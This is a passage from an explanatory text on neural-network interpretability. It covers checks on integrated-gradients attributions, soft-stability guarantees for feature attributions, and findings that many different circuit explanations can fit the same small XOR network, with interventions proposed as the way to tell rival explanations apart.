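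When exact patching takes too much compute, we can still partly check integrated gradients by adding up its scores. Exact scores add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. In the film-review example, the five-step scores added up to 0.8 instead of 1, so we can tell there is an error without computing any word's effect. A correct total is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because errors in different words' scores can cancel out.

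If exact scores still vary between prompts, the model may be using different mechanisms. This is probably the case in a dataset that mixes recalled facts with heuristic answers. Researchers can check by grouping the prompts by something they measured before tracing, such as whether the model gives the same answer when the subject is removed. If the scores vary much less within the groups than across the whole dataset, the grouping explains much of the instability. If they vary just as much, either the grouping is wrong or the variation has another source. Requiring similar scores across all prompts would penalise a method for detecting a real difference.

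### Model sensitivity and soft stability

A small change in the text can change the answer. Inserting "not" into "The film was good" should flip the predicted sentiment, and an attribution that hardly changed would miss the reason for the flip. Researchers should therefore compare how much the attribution changes with how much the output changes. Measuring the change in the model's internal representation can also help, because the model may reach the same output through a different computation.

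Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, measure a different kind of sensitivity, which they call soft stability. They keep only the highest-scoring features and ask how often the prediction survives when some of the hidden features return. The stability rate is

τᵣ = probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r hidden features return

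Each possible set of restored features is equally likely. If a 40-token text has 10 visible tokens and at most three more can be restored (r = 3), about 90 per cent of the possible sets restore exactly three, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of restoring just one.

The rate is a simple probability, so sampling can estimate it for any model. To be within ε of the true rate with confidence 1 − δ, the required number of samples is

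N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With 738 samples, the error is at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, however long the text is. A simpler guarantee needs only 59 samples. If the prediction stays the same in all 59, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of the possible additions change it. Jin and colleagues present this as a way to certify "hard" stability, under which no addition may change the prediction, but the guarantee allows rare exceptions.

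The study tested five ways of selecting features, including a random one, and kept the top 25 per cent of features. For image models, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selection. The differences were less clear for RoBERTa, a language model used to classify tweets.

Soft stability measures whether the model's prediction stays the same when tokens are added to the selection. It does not test whether another method, or a slightly different input, would produce the same attribution. It compares each enlarged selection with the original selection, not with the full text, so a selection that leads the model to the wrong label can be perfectly stable, as can one that includes every token. A user would also need to check that the selected tokens reproduce the original answer and that the model handles partly hidden text normally.

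Jin and colleagues also smooth the model by averaging its predictions over copies of the input with random features hidden. Hiding up to half of the features often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. But the guarantee applies only to the averaged model, and the original model may still be sensitive to the same additions.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

More than one explanation may pass every test, even with exact calculations and unlimited data. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the group behind the bootstrap experiments, tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable.

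They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list every circuit. They ran each circuit as a separate network with all other parts removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and kept the interpretations that matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

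The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that carried their intermediate results. One algorithm could, for example, compute "a or b" and "a and b", then return 1 if only the first is true. Another could compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", then return 1 if either is true. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. More than one explanation of a network can therefore pass strict causal tests.

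As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one matching algorithm and location. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

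Many of the circuits counted may overlap, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit can produce another. Others may each contain a different branch of the same OR. The counts therefore don't mean that each network used thousands of unrelated mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are far simpler than language models. Exhaustive searches are impossible in large models, so the number of competing explanations in them is unknown.

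If several circuits fit equally well, a search may return a different one after a small change in the data or settings. Each may still be a good account of what can produce the behaviour, but researchers would be wrong to present either as the only mechanism. Conversely, a search that always breaks ties in the same way will return the same one of the 85 circuits every time, so its results will be stable without revealing the other 84.

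*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more optimistically that robust explanations should help reveal faithful ones, and that some of their findings should hold across methods. This is reasonable for components that every valid circuit contains, because a claim that such a component is necessary does not depend on which circuit the search returned. But agreement between methods may be rare. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites research covering six methods and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between attributions of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods that are each stable can still disagree because they use different baselines or remove features differently. Methods can also agree because they share a bias.

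To choose between rival explanations, researchers need an intervention for which the explanations predict different outcomes. Suppose one explanation is that a model produces "Paris" through path A alone, and another is that it can use either A or B. Both predict that the model will still answer "Paris" when the experimenter disables B, but only the second predicts this when the experimenter disables A. If the model still answers "Paris" without A, the first explanation is wrong, no matter how often a search returned it.

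Choosing the smallest circuit is a weaker test, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that also require a causal reason for leaving components out. They note that several explanations may still be acceptable when no available intervention can distinguish them and the aim is only to predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions.
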